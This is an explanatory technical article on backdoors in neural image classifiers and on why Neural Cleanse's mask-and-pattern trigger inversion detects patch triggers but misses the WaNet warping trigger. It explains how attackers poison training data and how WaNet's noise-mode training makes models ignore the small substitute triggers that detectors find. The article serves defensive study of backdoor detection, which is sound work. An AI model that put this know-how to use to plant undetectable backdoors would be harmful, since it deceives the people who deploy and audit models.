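# Why mask-and-pattern trigger inversion fails on warping, filter and invisible backdoors

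## Backdoors in image classifiers and the mask-and-pattern search

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" in a car that reads traffic signs. Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights on labelled example images until the outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the rules by hand, and it is very hard to work them out from the trained weights. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has trained into a classifier in addition to its ordinary task. A backdoored model labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image has been changed in a particular way (the trigger), the model outputs a label the attacker chose (the target label), almost regardless of what the picture shows. Many papers call backdoors "trojans".

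In the usual example, described in *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), an attacker adds photographs of stop signs to the training images, each with a yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit". A car using the trained network will then read a real stop sign as a speed limit if it has a yellow sticky note on it. In this method, called BadNets, the attacker stamps a trigger on a share of the training images and relabels them, and the network is then trained as usual. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a clean, finished model by training it further. Users are exposed to both attacks because few of them train their own models. They pay a cloud service to do it or download a finished network from a public repository, and either way they don't see what went into the training.

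Li and colleagues also give a general definition of a backdoored classifier. Let F be a clean classifier and T a function that turns an image into its triggered version. The backdoored classifier G agrees with F on images without the trigger and outputs the target label on every image T(x). The definition does not restrict T, which may paste a white square into a corner, bend the whole picture slightly, recolour it like a phone photo filter, or add noise too faint for a person to see.

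### The defender's position

Whoever receives a model has to judge it without having seen its training. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a test for this situation. The defender has the trained network, a set of clean, correctly labelled images, and enough computing power to experiment. The defender can also compute the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. The defender does not have any triggered images or the attacker's training data, and does not know the target label, what the trigger looks like, or whether the model has a backdoor.

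Ordinary accuracy tests do little to detect a backdoor. In the four models that Wang and colleagues backdoored themselves, accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points, while the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label, exceeded 97%. One can measure ASR with the attacker's own trigger or with one that a defender has reconstructed, and the results may differ.

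The number of clean images available to the defender varies from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues used the training set for their search and got similar results with half of the test images. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, assume fewer than 20 per class. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, need only one per label, and report that Neural Cleanse does much worse with so few.

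The basic version of Wang and colleagues' test also assumes that the attacker's trigger works on images of every class and that most of the model's labels are free of backdoors.

The test rests on a simple idea. In a clean model, turning every image into a "speed limit" takes a large change, because the change has to drown out whatever the image already shows. In a backdoored model a sticker will do it. So for each label one looks for the smallest change that sends all images there, and compares the sizes. Wang and colleagues write this as a chain of inequalities:

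δ(target) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(any other label)

Here δ is the size of the smallest change that works for a given label, and |T| is the size of the attacker's trigger. The left-hand inequality holds almost by definition, because the attacker's trigger is a change that works and the smallest such change cannot be larger. But this requires that the search cover the attacker's kind of change and measure size on the same scale. The right-hand inequality is an expectation about how trained networks behave, and only experiments can support it.

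### Mask, pattern and the blending formula

Trigger inversion means recovering a working trigger from a trained model and some clean images, by optimization. To do this, one needs a description of a trigger in numbers that an optimizer can adjust. Neural Cleanse uses two sets of them. The pattern t is a full-size image of colours. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the original there. The triggered image x′ is a blend of the two:

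x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

The formula applies to each pixel separately, and all colour channels of a pixel share the same mask value. For example, if a pixel has red, green and blue values of 200, 120 and 40, the pattern colour is pure blue (0, 0, 255) and the mask value is 0.25, the result is 150, 90 and about 94. A mask value of 1 would turn the pixel pure blue, and a value of 0 would leave it unchanged. A patch in the corner fits this form exactly, with a mask of 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A faint watermark over the whole picture also fits, with a low mask value everywhere.

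Rearranging gives x′ − x = m·(t − x), so the formula can only move each pixel some fraction of the way towards a fixed colour. The colour and fraction at each position are the same for all images, and the change at one position doesn't depend on the colours at any other. A mask and pattern that work on nearly every image form a universal trigger. A sample-specific trigger changes pixels differently from image to image.

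The method measures a trigger's size by its mask norm, which is the sum of all the mask values (the L1 norm). A solid 4 × 4 patch has a norm of 16, and overwriting a whole 32 × 32 image gives 1,024. A faint trigger can still have a large norm if it covers the whole image. For example, a barely visible overlay with a mask value of 0.1 across that same image has a norm of about 102, as much as a solid patch of roughly 10 × 10 pixels.

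Wang and colleagues also describe the size as the number of pixels that the trigger replaces, which is exact only when every mask value is 0 or 1. The search often produces values in between. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues ran the search ten times on a normally trained model for small photographs and found that a large portion of the mask values were between 0 and 0.1. These small values contributed to the triggers' success. One trigger changed 725 pixels, and when the researchers set its smallest mask values to zero step by step, its success rate began to fall quickly at about 150 pixels.

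### The search for one label

For a candidate label y, the optimizer looks for the mask and pattern that minimize the following loss over the clean images:

cross-entropy(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The function f is the network, and |m| is the mask norm. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error, is here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and about 0.01 when it is 99%. One term of the loss falls as the blended images move into class y, and the other falls as the mask shrinks. Gradient descent changes the mask and the pattern in small steps while the network's weights stay fixed.

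The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working, and if it is too low, the mask stays larger than necessary. A value that suits one label may not suit another, so Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to get more than 99% of the clean images classified as the candidate class.

In the published program (Wang 2018, *visualizer.py*), λ, the weight on the size penalty, starts at zero, so the optimizer first searches for any trigger that works, however large. After ten steps in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, the program switches on the penalty. It then raises λ by a set factor after ten more such steps, and lowers it by a somewhat larger factor after ten steps in a row below 99%. The mask shrinks until the trigger begins to fail, then recovers, then shrinks again. The program keeps a copy of the smallest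 mask that has met the 99% mark, and stops early once λ has both risen and fallen and that mask has hardly shrunk for twenty steps.

Neural Cleanse repeats this search for every label in the model, since any of them could be the target. For a face recognizer with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total. To save time, they also suggest running a few iterations for every label, then finishing the search only for the most promising hundred and a random sample of the rest. If the attacker's trigger works only on images of one class, the defender has to search every ordered pair of source and target labels, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43 for a set of 43 traffic signs.

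### Comparing the labels

The search produces one mask norm per label. Some classification tasks need larger changes than others, so whether the smallest norm is suspicious depends on the rest. Neural Cleanse uses a standard outlier test based on the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the labels' distances from the median norm. A label's anomaly index is its own distance from the median norm divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The method counts a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

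In an invented example, a model has ten labels, and the search returns norms of 14, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85. The median norm is 71. The median distance from 71 is 7, and 1.4826 × 7 is about 10.4.

| Mask norm | Distance from 71 | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 57 | 5.5 |
| 60 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 66 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 72 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 75 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 78 | 7 | 0.7 |
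| 80 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 85 | 14 | 1.3 |

The label at 14 is far below the rest, and the defender would report it as the target of a backdoor. If the 14 were 62 and the other norms stayed the same, the median would still be 71 and the median distance still 7. No label below the median would have an index above about 1.1. The label at 85 would have an index of 1.3, but that is below the threshold, and the method ignores unusually large norms anyway. The defender would therefore pass this model as clean. With these ten labels, the method flags only norms below about 50, so it would miss a backdoor whose smallest working mask had a norm of 55, even if the search had recovered that mask perfectly.

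The median makes the test robust, because an outlier would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and so look less extreme. By that measure, the label at 14 in the first list would lie only about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. The constant 1.4826 converts the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve, as Chen, Fu and colleagues explain in *DeepInspect*. On the same assumption, about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, roughly half of them on the small side, so a clean model with a thousand labels would have about twenty suspicious ones by chance. However, mask norms need not follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues note that the distribution of norms is lopsided because a norm cannot fall below zero, but they cite later statistical work which found that the test copes with asymmetric data.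 Having few labels is also a problem, and with only two the index cannot single out either.

### Detectors built on the same search

Several later methods keep the blending formula. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds penalties for masks that are very large, scattered, or placed over the main object in the picture, and it replaces the mask norm in the outlier test with its own score. K-Arm, by Shen and colleagues, gives each colour channel its own mask value and saves time by choosing the most promising label to optimize next after each round. ABS, by Liu and colleagues, belongs only partly to this group. It first looks for individual neurons that push the output strongly towards one label, then inverts a trigger that excites them, and it handles photo filters separately. DeepInspect, by Chen and colleagues, differs more. It trains a second network to generate a perturbation and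 adds this to the image without a mask, keeping only Neural Cleanse's comparison of sizes across labels.

These methods deliberately cover a limited range of triggers. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of an image. Shen and colleagues exclude filters and other large triggers. High detection scores within those limits are not evidence that the methods can detect a filter or a warp.

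### Why the search always returns a mask

The search always finds a trigger, even for a clean label. If the mask is 1 everywhere and the pattern is a photograph of a stop sign, every blended image becomes that photograph, and any classifier that recognizes it will label all of them "stop sign". The success rate is 100%, and the mask norm equals the number of pixels. This works for any label of any model that can recognize at least one image of each class, so the optimizer only has to find a trigger with a smaller mask.

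Guo and colleagues similarly observe that the optimization yields a solution for every label of every network, and they attribute this to the many local optima of the loss. A local optimum is a solution that no small adjustment improves, although a better one may exist elsewhere. Local optima explain why the search can stop at a poor mask, but the photograph argument would hold even for a perfect optimizer.

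The search does not always find the planted trigger. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane" in a classifier of small photographs. The result depended on the random starting point: Neural Cleanse returned something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a shape that probably stood for an airplane's wing 40% of the time. On the label "deer", which had no backdoor, it produced what looked like an antler. Features like these push a classifier towards their class, so they count as solutions to the search.

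Tao and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which they searched a normally trained model for a trigger that would make it classify sea turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse returned a trigger that altered about 27,000 pixels and worked on only 28% of new turtle images, while their own optimizer found one that altered 822 pixels and worked on 70%. A large mask from Neural Cleanse therefore does not prove that no small one exists. If no mask has reached the 99% success threshold by the end of the run, Wang's published code returns the current mask anyway, and users must check its success rate to see that it missed the threshold, because the norm alone does not show this.

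When Neural Cleanse misses a backdoor, the target label's mask norm usually doesn't stand out from those of the other labels. This can happen for several reasons. The blending formula may be unable to express the attacker's trigger. The trigger's pixel changes may vary so much between images that no single mask and pattern reproduces them. The formula may be able to express the trigger, but only with a large mask. Or the search may find a small mask for the target label, but the other labels may have small masks too.

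When a trigger does not fit the formula, the first question is whether the model also responds to a change that does. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as behaviour that appears if and only if the specific trigger is present, but training rarely produces a backdoor that strict. A network that has learned to react to one change usually reacts to some similar ones. A mask and pattern that activates the backdoor without being the attacker's trigger is called a substitute trigger, and a small one is enough for the outlier test to work. Trigger exclusivity is the degree to which a model responds only to the exact trigger and not to similar changes. An attacker can increase it during training, and if the trigger lies outside the formula, the left-hand inequality of Wang and colleagues then gives the defender no guarantee.

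## The patch trigger, where the search works

Neural Cleanse works well on BadNets-style backdoors, where the trigger is a small solid patch in a fixed place. The patch fits the blending formula exactly, looks the same on every image and covers about 1% of the picture. Wang and colleagues justify their method with a short argument about such triggers, and their experiments test most steps of that argument.

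### The shortcut argument

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and an image gets a new label when a change moves it across a boundary. Wang and colleagues illustrate a backdoor's effect with three labels, A, B and C, side by side on a line. In the clean model, an image of B or C has to move along the line to reach A. Backdoor training adds a second axis, which measures how much of the trigger an image contains. A short step along this axis now takes any image of B or C into a region that the model labels A. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut.

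The length of this step is δ(target) in the inequality δ(target) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(any other label). The right-hand part assumes that attackers keep triggers small so that people do not notice them, and that clean labels need far larger changes.

The bound on the left assumes that the attacker's trigger works on all the images in the search. Neural Cleanse looks for masks with a success rate of 99%, and three of the four patches that Wang and colleagues planted themselves worked on only about 97% of test images. The bound strictly did not cover those three, but the search still returned masks smaller than the patches.

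However, a trigger that people overlook can still have a large mask norm, as the faint overlay showed. Wang and colleagues mention that attackers might find ways to enlarge a trigger without making it more obvious, but leave this to future work.

There is also evidence that clean labels do not always need large changes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives an example of a very small patch that acts as a trigger in a network nobody had tampered with. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes similar "natural trojans" and attributes them to shortcuts in ordinary training data, such as cows that always appear on grass. The gap between the target label and the others therefore has to be measured for each model, and in some models it is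 too narrow for the comparison to work.

### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in four classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two for faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, 4 × 4 pixels for the digits and signs, 5 × 5 for YouTube Face and 24 × 24 for the larger PubFig images. They stamped it on 10% to 20% of the training images and relabelled those as a randomly chosen target. They also tested two face recognizers from other researchers, with backdoors planted by a different method, the Trojan Attack. One has a coloured square in the corner as its trigger (Trojan Square), and the other has text with a symbol (Trojan Watermark). Each trigger covers 7% of the image.

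All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean versions stayed below 2. In each backdoored model, the target label had by far the smallest mask norm of the labels examined. The method also worked when Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels and, on GTSRB, with triangles and checkerboards.

In the backdoored YouTube Face model, 23 labels without a backdoor also crossed the threshold of 2, as did one in Trojan Square. Chance does not explain the 23 very well. If mask norms followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 labels would cross the threshold on the small side by chance, but none did in the clean YouTube Face model, which has just as many labels. Wang and colleagues say that the falsely flagged labels are easier to reach than the rest. Training with the backdoor may have made them easier to reach, but they do not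 examine this possibility. They consider the false alarms harmless, because retraining the model to resist the triggers found for these labels lowered accuracy by less than 1%. A user who only wants to know which label the attacker chose would still have 24 candidates, although the right one had the smallest norm.

Detection also depends on the size of the patch. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels. The recovered masks grew with it, and once the square was larger than 14 × 14, or 19% of the image, the target label no longer stood out. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. They argue that when there are more labels, it takes a larger mask to move every image into a clean label, so larger triggers can still be detected.

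### Recovered and original triggers

The search does not return the attacker's trigger exactly. The following table compares the recovered trigger with the original in the six models. The last column measures how much the two triggers activate the same neurons in the second-to-last layer. Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons most important to each trigger, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

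| Model | Original norm | Recovered norm | Recovered as share of original | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger was in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the colour models many were not white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. The network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different patch can work better. The size penalty also removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. Each recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images.

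For Trojan Square, by contrast, the search found a trigger with a norm of 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's, and it looked different and lay elsewhere on the image. The clean version of the network had no label with an unusually small mask, so the attack must have made this small trigger possible, although the attacker didn't design it and presumably didn't know about it.

The design of the Trojan Attack helps to explain this. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) starts from a finished network, without its training data. The attacker chooses a shape and a place for the trigger, then picks a neuron inside the network that pixels in that area can easily influence. An optimizer sets the pixel values in that area to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, in one example raising its value from 0 to 107. The attacker then generates artificial training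 images for every person the network can recognise, stamps the trigger on copies of them, and retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, so that a strong signal from it leads to the target label. Any other pattern that excites the neuron could therefore also activate the backdoor, and nothing in the procedure makes the attacker's trigger the smallest such pattern.

Wang and colleagues put more weight on the explanation that retraining around a few neurons also changes how the network responds to others, which widens the range of patterns that work as triggers. Their measurements fit this explanation better, because an overlap of 0.10 means the two triggers share less than a fifth of their most important neurons. The triggers are still partly related, since the neurons tied to the backdoor had an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered trigger and 17.1 with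 the attacker's.

The difference matters when a defender tries to repair the model. Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. On GTSRB, switching off 30% of the neurons in the layer cut the success rates of both the recovered trigger and the attacker's to almost zero. In the Trojan Square model, the same treatment reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the attacker's at 87.3%.

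Retraining worked better. Wang and colleagues added the recovered trigger to a fifth of the images in a small training set, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more pass through the data. The attacker's trigger then worked on 0.14% of images on GTSRB and 3.7% in Trojan Square. The recovered trigger made the difference on GTSRB, since the attack still worked on 95.7% of images after retraining on clean images alone. In Trojan Square, clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.9%, so the low rate there is weak evidence that the recovered trigger resembles the attacker's.

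The mask norm therefore measures, at best, the smallest mask and pattern to which the model responds, rather than the attacker's trigger. If the optimizer gets stuck, the norm will be larger. Measuring the smallest mask instead of the attacker's trigger often helps detection. Neural Cleanse flagged Trojan Square because the mask it found had a norm of 311, and the attacker's trigger, at 3,481, was not part of the comparison.

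### Other evidence for substitute triggers

Patches other than the attacker's can also trigger a BadNets backdoor. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a single 3 × 3 patch in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then repeated the inversion from different random starting points, keeping the patch size at 3 × 3, and found a wide, continuous range of working patches, many of them more effective than the original. Repair worked better when it covered this range. In tests with many different patches, after they retrained models on one recovered trigger with the correct labels, the attacker's trigger still worked on 2.4% to 51.4% of images. When they retrained on samples from the whole range, this fell to between 1.2% and 5.9%.

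Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found substitute triggers partly by hand. They backdoored classifiers for larger photographs with a 30 × 30 patch of random colours. For each classifier they built a smoothed version, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans the copies with a denoising program and takes the classifier's most common answer. They altered images until the smoothed version gave a wrong label. With backdoored classifiers, the altered images contained conspicuous coloured blotches. A person then made a new 30 × 30 patch from a blotch, either by cutting it out or by using its main colour.

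These patches also worked on other images. In a model that distinguishes pandas from airplanes, the best patch had a success rate of 98.8%, against 91.6% for the attacker's own. In a model with five classes, the figures were 89.2% and 72.6%. The test sets were small, with 50 and 200 images, but Sun and colleagues also ran the procedure on clean classifiers, where the resulting patches caused few errors. In a separate study, five volunteers used the method on models from TrojAI, and their patches worked on 97% of images in backdoored models and 6% in clean ones. This difference makes it unlikely that the patches simply exploit a weakness all classifiers share.

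A model may also have several triggers for one label. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a GTSRB model, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target label. One run of the search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

### Alternative triggers after a repair

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied what remains of a backdoor after a defender makes the model ignore the original trigger. They backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with a BadNets patch and three other kinds of trigger, then repaired them with two published methods. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it with a clean network as a teacher. In the patch model, the original trigger's success rate fell from about 97% to 12% after BAN and 9% after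 NAD, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Abad and colleagues then searched the repaired models for other changes that produced the target label, and found some that worked on 81% of images after BAN and 63% after NAD. Across all four kinds of trigger, the success rates of these new changes ranged from 63% to 87%.

To find these alternatives, they calculate the difference between the network's average internal state on clean images and its average state on the same images with the attacker's trigger, which they call the backdoor direction. For each image, an optimizer then adjusts the pixels within a fixed limit to make the target label more probable and move the internal state along that direction. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger could not do this, because calculating the direction requires the trigger.

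These results are limited evidence about Neural Cleanse because the optimizer produces a separate noise pattern for each image, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one mask and pattern for all of them. Abad and colleagues leave universal alternatives to future work. Even a universal pattern might not have a small mask. If it changed every pixel of a 32 × 32 image by 32 of the 255 brightness levels, the largest change they allow in their main tests, the mask norm would be at least 128, more than that of a solid 11 × 11 patch.

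It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the backdoor. Noise computed for a single image can push an ordinary classifier towards almost any label, and Abad and colleagues do not report the same targeted attack on clean models. Following the backdoor direction should help separate the backdoor's effect from this ordinary vulnerability. However, their backdoor region includes every internal state that the model labels as the target, including those produced by genuine pictures of the target class. Some of the 63% to 87% success may therefore come from ordinary vulnerability. Sun and colleagues' patches are better evidence for the kind of substitute Neural Cleanse can find, because each patch worked on many images and clean models were largely immune to them.

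### Five conditions for detection

Trigger inversion has also done well on much larger collections of models. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, where teams had to pick out the backdoored models from a mixed set. In four image-classifier rounds in 2020 and 2021, a team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.92. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Another team's inversion method scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same rounds, so performance depends heavily on the details of the method.

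Reese and colleagues also note that inversion assumes a consistent and small trigger. The experiments on patches suggest a fuller list of conditions:

1. The blending formula can express the attacker's trigger.
2. The same trigger works on nearly all images.
3. Its mask is small.
4. If the attacker's trigger does not meet these requirements, the model also responds to a small substitute that does.
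5. The other labels need clearly larger masks, and their norms are similar enough to serve as a baseline.

The search can succeed without a substitute if the attacker's trigger can be expressed as a mask and pattern, works on nearly all images, and is small. Otherwise, detection depends on whether a small substitute exists. In both cases, the other labels must provide a usable baseline. The BadNets patches, which covered about 1% of the image, were detectable without a substitute. The Trojan Square trigger met the first two conditions but was large, and the search found a much smaller substitute.

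A substitute can help in the same way when the formula cannot express the attacker's trigger. The search does not use that trigger. It looks only for masks and patterns that produce the target label, and the outlier test compares only their sizes. If S is a mask and pattern that activates the backdoor, then δ(target) ≤ |S|, whatever trigger the attacker used. Suppose the trigger bends the image slightly, which no mask and pattern can do, and the network has learned to recognize it by small breaks in straight edges. A few painted pixels that look like such a break might then activate the backdoor too.

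Whether the network responds to such pixels depends on how the attacker trained it. An attacker can make it respond more selectively to the real trigger by adding correctly labeled training images with changes that resemble the trigger. Neural Cleanse can detect the warping backdoor WaNet when the attacker skips this step. Explaining why the search misses a backdoor therefore requires showing both that the trigger lies outside the formula and why the model had no small substitute, or why that substitute did not stand out from those found for other labels.

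## The warping trigger (WaNet)

WaNet is a backdoor whose trigger bends the whole picture very slightly. A round traffic sign becomes a little less round, and a straight edge curves by a pixel or less. As Nguyen and Tran explain in *WaNet* (2021), most earlier triggers add something to the picture that people easily notice, such as a patch, stripes or a fake reflection. A warp only moves colours that are already there. Nguyen and Tran found that people are bad at recognizing such small distortions, while neural networks are very good at it.

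### How the warp moves pixels

The attacker starts by making a warping field M, which assigns a small displacement M(p) to every pixel position p. The warped image x′ takes its colour at p from a slightly different place in the original image x:

x′(p) = x(p + M(p))

This place usually lies between pixels, so the program mixes the colours of the nearest pixels, giving closer pixels more weight. If the displacement is a quarter of a pixel to the right, for instance, the new colour is 75% the pixel's own and 25% its right-hand neighbour's.

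To build the field, the attacker lays a coarse grid of k × k control points over the image and draws a random horizontal and vertical displacement for each point. The attacker then rescales these numbers so that their average size is s, the strength of the warp, and smoothly interpolates between the control points to get displacements for the other pixels. Finally, the attacker clips the field so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the image.

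Nguyen and Tran use k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 16 control points determine how all 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image move. The horizontal and vertical displacements at those points average half a pixel, and the largest are about one pixel. The warp was almost invisible when k was below 6 and s was below 0.75.

The attacker draws the random field once and uses it for every image, both in training and in later attacks. Nguyen and Tran preferred a smooth, irregular warp to a simple rotation or change of perspective because camera movement also produces those, so an ordinary photograph could look just like a triggered one.

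### Why the change depends on the picture

When the displacement is small and the brightness varies smoothly, a simple approximation describes what the warp does to each pixel:

x′(p) ≈ x(p) + ∇x(p) · M(p)

∇x(p) is the image gradient, which measures how fast the brightness changes horizontally and vertically around p. Suppose the brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.2 per pixel towards the right, and the warp takes the colour from half a pixel to the right. The pixel then brightens by 0.1. If the brightness falls by 0.2 per pixel instead, the same displacement darkens the pixel by 0.1.

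In a flat area, such as a clear sky, the gradient is zero and the pixel keeps its colour whatever the displacement. A displacement along an edge also changes nothing, because the brightness is constant in that direction. The warp therefore changes pixels mainly where the displacement crosses an edge, and every picture has its edges in different places.

A small movement can change pixel values a great deal, so two pictures may look nearly identical to a person but differ greatly pixel by pixel. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) uses this effect to design deformations that make ordinary classifiers fail. For Inception-v3, a classifier of photographs, the largest displacement in a successful deformation averaged 0.6 pixels, and the largest change in any colour value averaged 20% of the full range. For one classifier of handwritten digits, which have very sharp edges, the averages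 were 1.2 pixels and 75%. *ADef* tailors each deformation to one image, so WaNet's changes need not be as large.

### Why no mask and pattern can copy a warp

The blending formula changes a pixel by m·(t − x), so the result depends only on the mask, the pattern and the pixel's own value. The result of a warp also depends on the neighbouring pixels. The following table uses a single row of six pixels to show that the formula cannot imitate this. Here the warp moves every sampling point half a pixel to the right, so each pixel becomes the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. The last pixel has no such neighbour and keeps its value.

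| | Original row | Row after the warp | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row with an edge | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0 becomes 0.5 |
| Flat row | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 stays 0 |

The third pixel is 0 in both original rows, so the blending formula gives (1 − m)·0 + m·t = m·t in both. To copy the warp, m·t would have to equal 0.5 for one row and 0 for the other, which is impossible. The best compromise is m·t = 0.25, which is off by 0.25 in each row.

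The same argument applies to real images. Wherever the field displaces a pixel, two images can agree at that pixel but differ at the neighbour from which the warp takes its colour. The warp then gives the pixel a different value in each image, but a fixed mask and pattern must give it the same value in both. This is true for a mask of any size, so a longer search or a weaker size penalty would not help.

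WaNet therefore doesn't meet the first of the five conditions for detection, which is that the blending formula can express the attacker's trigger. Its pixel changes also differ from image to image, so Abad and colleagues class it as sample-specific, although the attacker needs only one warping field.

However, the proof only rules out an exact copy, and a simpler substitute trigger may still work.

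### Attack results

In Nguyen and Tran's training data, about 10% of the images carry the warp and the target label. Another 20% keep their correct labels but carry an altered warp, made by adding a random displacement to the field at every pixel. The remaining 70% are ordinary. Nguyen and Tran call the training on altered warps "noise mode". The model has to learn to associate the target label with the original field and ignore the altered ones.

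The WaNet paper tests the attack on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the paper sorts into eight classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes: heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Accuracy on altered warps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
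| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28 | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 32 × 32 | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 8 | 64 × 64 | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The attack success rate is close to 99% or higher on all four. The last column shows that the models learned to ignore altered warps, since their accuracy on images with these warps is at most 2.3 percentage points lower than on clean images.

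The attack does not depend on a particular warping field. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different random field, and the attack success rate averaged 99.40% with very little variation. The rate falls when the warp is too weak or the grid too coarse, because the warped images then look so much like clean ones that their wrong labels act as ordinary label noise during training. This limits how subtle the attacker can make the trigger.

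To test whether people notice the warp, Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 traffic sign images with 25 triggered versions and asked 40 people to judge whether each image was genuine. They explained the attack to the participants beforehand. They repeated the test with four earlier kinds of trigger: patches, blended overlays, stripes and reflections. For WaNet, 28.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with at most 7.7% for the earlier triggers.

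The 28.0% includes genuine images that people took for fakes. People accepted 38.6% of the warped images as genuine, while guessing would have produced 50%. Trained observers can therefore spot many of the warped signs. Two of the easiest to spot were a circular sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved right edge.

### Neural Cleanse with and without noise mode

Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on the four models, and every model's anomaly index was below the threshold of 2. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the index was even lower than for a clean model. They plot the indices as bars without printing the values. They attribute the result to the difference between warping and the blended patches that Neural Cleanse looks for.

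The WaNet paper's ablation study, which removes one part of the method to see what that part does, shows that this explanation is incomplete. Models trained with the warp but without noise mode had similar clean accuracy and attack success to models trained with both. Neural Cleanse flagged the models without noise mode, even though their trigger was just as impossible to express as a mask and pattern.

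The recovered patterns help explain the difference. For the label "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the search on a clean model returned a shape like an airplane, large enough to overwrite whatever the image showed. On the WaNet model trained without noise mode, it returned a much smaller pattern of scattered points. With noise mode, the pattern was again large and similar to the clean model's. Nguyen and Tran found the same contrast on MNIST and GTSRB and with a second target label.

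The WaNet paper concludes that without noise mode, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of the warp itself. The scattered points were a substitute trigger that exploited these artefacts.

Nguyen and Tran do not say what the artefacts were, but softened edges are one possibility. In the six-pixel row, the warp turned a sharp step from 0 to 1 into a softer one, with 0.5 in between. Because the field is fixed, it always softens edges most at the same positions. A network could learn to detect softened edges there without detecting how the picture bends, and a few painted dots might then produce a similar signal.

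Noise mode would make such a cue unreliable. The extra displacements vary from pixel to pixel, so they disturb edges all over the image, but the images keep their correct labels. A network that relied on disturbed edges would mislabel many of these images during training. To tell them from attack images, it probably has to respond to the smooth field as a whole, which a few dots cannot imitate. This would explain why the small pattern disappeared.

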